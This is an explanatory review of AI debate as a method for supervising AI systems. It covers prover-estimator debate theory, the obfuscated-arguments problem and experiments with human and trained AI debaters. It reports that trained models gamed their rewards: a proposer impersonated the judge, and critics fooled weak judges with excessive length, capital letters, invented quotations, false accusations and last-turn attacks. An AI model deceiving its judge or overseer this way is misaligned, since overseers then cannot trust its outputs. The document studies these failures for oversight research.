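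Suppose that Alice is lying and has split a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which one. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If her answer is scored against the truth and we ignore the rising stakes, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero. Alice therefore gains nothing on average from a mistake that neither system can find, whereas under the older rules Bob would have lost for failing to find it.

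Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth, and this Bob needs only a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3n), where n is the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. Experiments are needed to find out whether training would produce a good estimator, and researchers tried one in 2026.

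### The stability assumption

The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Without stability, Bob could be completely wrong about a claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and Alice would gain too little from pointing out the errors.

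Suppose the question is whether most published studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies. A one-in-four chance of error in each favourable study could therefore be enough to reverse the conclusion for certain, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

If the conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims. An honest argument with the same shape as the formal-logic example, with two necessary claims at each of ten splits, has a ρ of 2. Honesty's guaranteed advantage then shrinks to the order of 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which is no better than searching the tree at random.

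The original theorem had an error caused by how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the work later, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version of the paper has the corrected result.

### Barnes's objection

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post introducing the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) wrote that stability is required "for usefulness, but not for safety". Alice gains nothing by lying even when her argument is unstable, but she may also lose when she is honest if she has only an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also accept that the protocol can't tell true conclusions from false ones when the argument is unstable, so it rejects both.

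Barnes, commenting on the post, was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post. The 2020 problem was to distinguish certain honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. As she understood the definition of stability, it ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps.

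Irving replied that he agreed with her overall assessment. The post had left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Brown-Cohen and Irving could show that stable arguments exist where enough independent evidence supports the truth, but a judge would still need some reason to think the evidence was independent. The protocol therefore removes the reward for obfuscation but also rejects an unknown number of correct answers.

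That uncertainty also affects a plan for using debate in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage the work of the company using it. The sketch is based on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. The developer would have to show that training had taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving mostly correct answers, that continued training keeps the agent honest once deployed, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

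The claim that good play means correct answers depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and on questions that have stable answers. In their sketch of a safety argument, Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence of stability blank. They wrote that the protocol returns no answer to unstable questions, which is safe but of little use if it happens often. They also noted that without the protection of cross-examination, a debater in prover-estimator debate might again define the same term differently in different subclaims. They did not think anyone could yet use the sketch to make a strong argument that an AI system is safe.

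## Later tests with human debaters and with trained AI debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran the best-known later experiment with human debaters, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to debate hard questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, in turns of up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could not pass off invented ones. The judge could question both sides, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

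For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Advisers arguing for a wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, while debaters doing the same succeeded in 16% of debates.

Debate beat the baseline, which was the aim. It fell short of the 90% that Barnes's team had demanded, partly because some questions were faulty. Michael and colleagues estimated that even perfect judging would have scored only about 92.5%. Every judge in the better half scored at least 90%. The debaters were students from a debate team, so they had at least practised defending positions they didn't hold, but the researchers warned that there might be strong dishonest strategies that they had failed to find or had given up on too easily.

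Experiments with more judges and shorter debates have produced lower figures. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate between AI systems and 60.0% after consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argue both the true and the false side of little-known scientific and technical topics. People who judged a single debate alone were right 41.3% of the time before it and 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy. Weighting the votes of several judges by their confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%.

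### Barnes's and Irving's advice

In 2025, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Barnes said she favoured experiments with better-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with the debate. She wanted researchers to ask whether the judge got the right answer "with very high reliability". An experiment meant to show a statistically significant improvement needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment, published in 2026, were at most 600 words long.

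Irving replied that he had recently been making the same point about high standards, and that he thought Barnes's experiments had higher standards than some of the later ones. He thought the experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments, and that researchers had therefore done too little work on the details of the problem. He wanted both more experiments with people and datasets designed to bring out such arguments.

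### Training as a stronger attacker

Michael and colleagues had suggested that finding the strongest dishonest strategies might be practical only with AI debaters. A human volunteer can try only a limited number of tricks. Training rewards a model every time it wins a verdict, so if the model happens to find a weakness in the judge, it learns to exploit it again. Winning through the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right is called judge hacking.

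Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made an early attempt at such training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions and found that AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. They found no such effect for consultancy.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a larger test at Google DeepMind. One player, Alice, solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticises the solution. Both are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The judge is not trained. The researchers used the right answers only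 to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

| What supplied Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers ((74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45), a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues attached more importance to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice had learned to insert passages impersonating the judge or Bob, and these appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob as critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters most on tasks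 with no known answers, where a developer cannot tell when to stop training. The evidence comes from three runs without a critic and four with one, all on mathematics.

In another experiment, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but Alice learned during training to ignore the instruction, and accuracy rose to roughly its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues think that solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is the closest their work comes to testing Barnes's dishonest debater, but Barnes's volunteers had to keep defending the wrong answer, whereas Alice could switch to the right one. The result is therefore good evidence about what the reward encourages, but weaker evidence about how well a debater committed to lying would do.

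### Critics that hack the judge

The DeepMind result depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticisms. In preliminary runs without a limit, his criticisms grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the paper, that accuracy then collapsed. The researchers therefore penalised Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. They acknowledge that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

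Even with the limit, Bob did not become honest. Under one version of its instructions, Bob was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and it often did early in training but rarely did later, because it was rewarded only for votes against Alice. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge, though Alice also began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

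Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding Bob for the truth. Bob learned reasonably well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the correct verdict, even with no opponent trying to mislead the judge. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

A smaller experiment from July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, produced a more extreme case. The debaters were copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the main judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One debater proposed a solution to a competition maths problem and the other criticised it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic had the last word.

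The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weaker judge, it ended between the accuracy of a proposer with no critic and that of one rewarded for known answers. But in the longer version, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in strong, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The same trend appeared more gradually when Qwen itself was the judge. The gain in accuracy is tentative because the main results come from a single random seed and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this led the researchers to weaken it by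 limiting its reasoning.

It is also unclear how much is gained by training the critic. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution, then favouring those the judge scored best for each side. On programming questions, favouring the solutions the judge scored best made them less accurate when there was no critic. Adding a critic generally helped, but choosing the most damaging criticisms made no clear difference. The main experiment had 28 questions, so it could have missed a small effect.

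### Which judges a critic can help

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reported in June 2026 that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. They tested models without training them, on programming, logic and mathematics. On logic puzzles, debate made the weaker Claude and Gemini judges about 11 percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. Debate brought no significant gain with Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest judges. In their preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they say that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

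This was a gentler test than Barnes's, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and was not assigned to mislead. Judges were still vulnerable to mistaken critics. For one pair of Qwen models that did benefit from debate, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap may exist because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspected that the judges were largely accepting the critic's opinion without scrutiny.

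Carro and colleagues found similarly mixed results with AI judges. Gemini 3 Flash answered 96% of questions correctly after debate, which would have met the 2020 standard, but it had already answered 93% correctly before reading anything. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could have been chance. Barnes's team had avoided questions this easy for the judge.

### A different target

In 2020, a correct answer losing to a false criticism counted as a failure of the protocol, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept such losses. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they mostly do not care what Bob says as long as Alice's answers improve. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer and regard the protocol as working correctly even if Bob lies.

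This is a reasonable target for a method whose final product is the first answer. Training can improve that answer even when most verdicts are wrong, because it depends on which of several attempts at a problem earns more. Suppose a judge influenced by a hostile critic accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones (these numbers are invented). The judge rejects most correct solutions, but they are still four times as likely to be accepted as incorrect ones, so training still favors them. This probably explains how the proposer in the July experiment kept improving while the judge got worse.

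But the critic also keeps learning. If it learns to defeat correct and incorrect solutions equally often, the proposer has nothing left to learn from, which may be what happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit. The researchers could see accuracy collapse because they had an answer key. On a research plan or a policy question they would have only the judge's verdicts, so it would matter a good deal whether those were right. The same is true for anyone using a debate to check a particular answer. The older requirement, that the honest side should win, is harder to meet but gives more assurance in these cases.

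### Rhetoric in 2026 and evasion in 2019

The tricks that work on AI judges are cruder than those that worked on human judges in the early debates. In 2019, a dishonest debater dodged questions or pretended not to understand them until the judge lost track. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say Bob used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". A person who had spent an hour on the debate would probably find this suspicious.

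The 2026 critics also worked under different rules. They mostly spoke once, about a whole solution, and did not have to defend a particular objection in a further round. Under the OpenAI team's rules, Alice could have challenged an invented quotation and made it the subject of the next round, where the judge would only have had to compare it with the text. If both sides had written at the same time, the July critic would also not have had the last word. These remedies may not be enough for a judge that is swayed by emphatic language, since that critic won even though its self-contradiction was in plain view. But the judges in the 2026 tests were weak and the rules were simple, so their failures are little evidence of how the full 2020 protocol would hold up against a trained attacker.

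Ambiguity also remains a problem. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from one general position on the topic, because they feared that two models trained to be truthful would otherwise converge on the same view and word it differently.

### Obfuscated arguments remain untested

None of these experiments tests whether a debater can win with an obfuscated argument. In the 2023 experiment, an honest debater who had read the story could usually look for a passage that contradicted the liar. The DeepMind critic was allowed to attack any part of a solution, but the researchers did not measure how often it detected that a mistake existed but could not locate it. To handle this case, one version of Bob's instructions told Bob not to call a solution correct just because no mistake was visible, and to direct the judge to the part most worth checking. Training with this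 version led to the same nitpicking as training with the other.

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou came closest in subject by training models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to remove the reward for obfuscation. They used small Llama models, mainly one with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and questions about long stories. They had larger models check the prover's subclaims and treated the results as the truth. They trained the estimator to match those results and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

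The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50%. Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements mostly show agents that failed to learn the game. They acknowledge that their debates were too shallow for many of the cases where obfuscation arises, and that they did not measure obfuscation. Their result suggests that the protocol is hard to train, at least with small models, but neither supports nor undermines the theory.

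Jacob Pfau, replying to Barnes in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, proposed a more direct way to measure how often honest debaters have the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate requires. In his test, the debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem but the judge cannot, and they debate whether that proof uses some other named theorem. The dishonest debater can offer a correct proof that differs from the textbook's, so the honest debater cannot win by finding an error and has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau did not know what would count as independent evidence for such a judgement.
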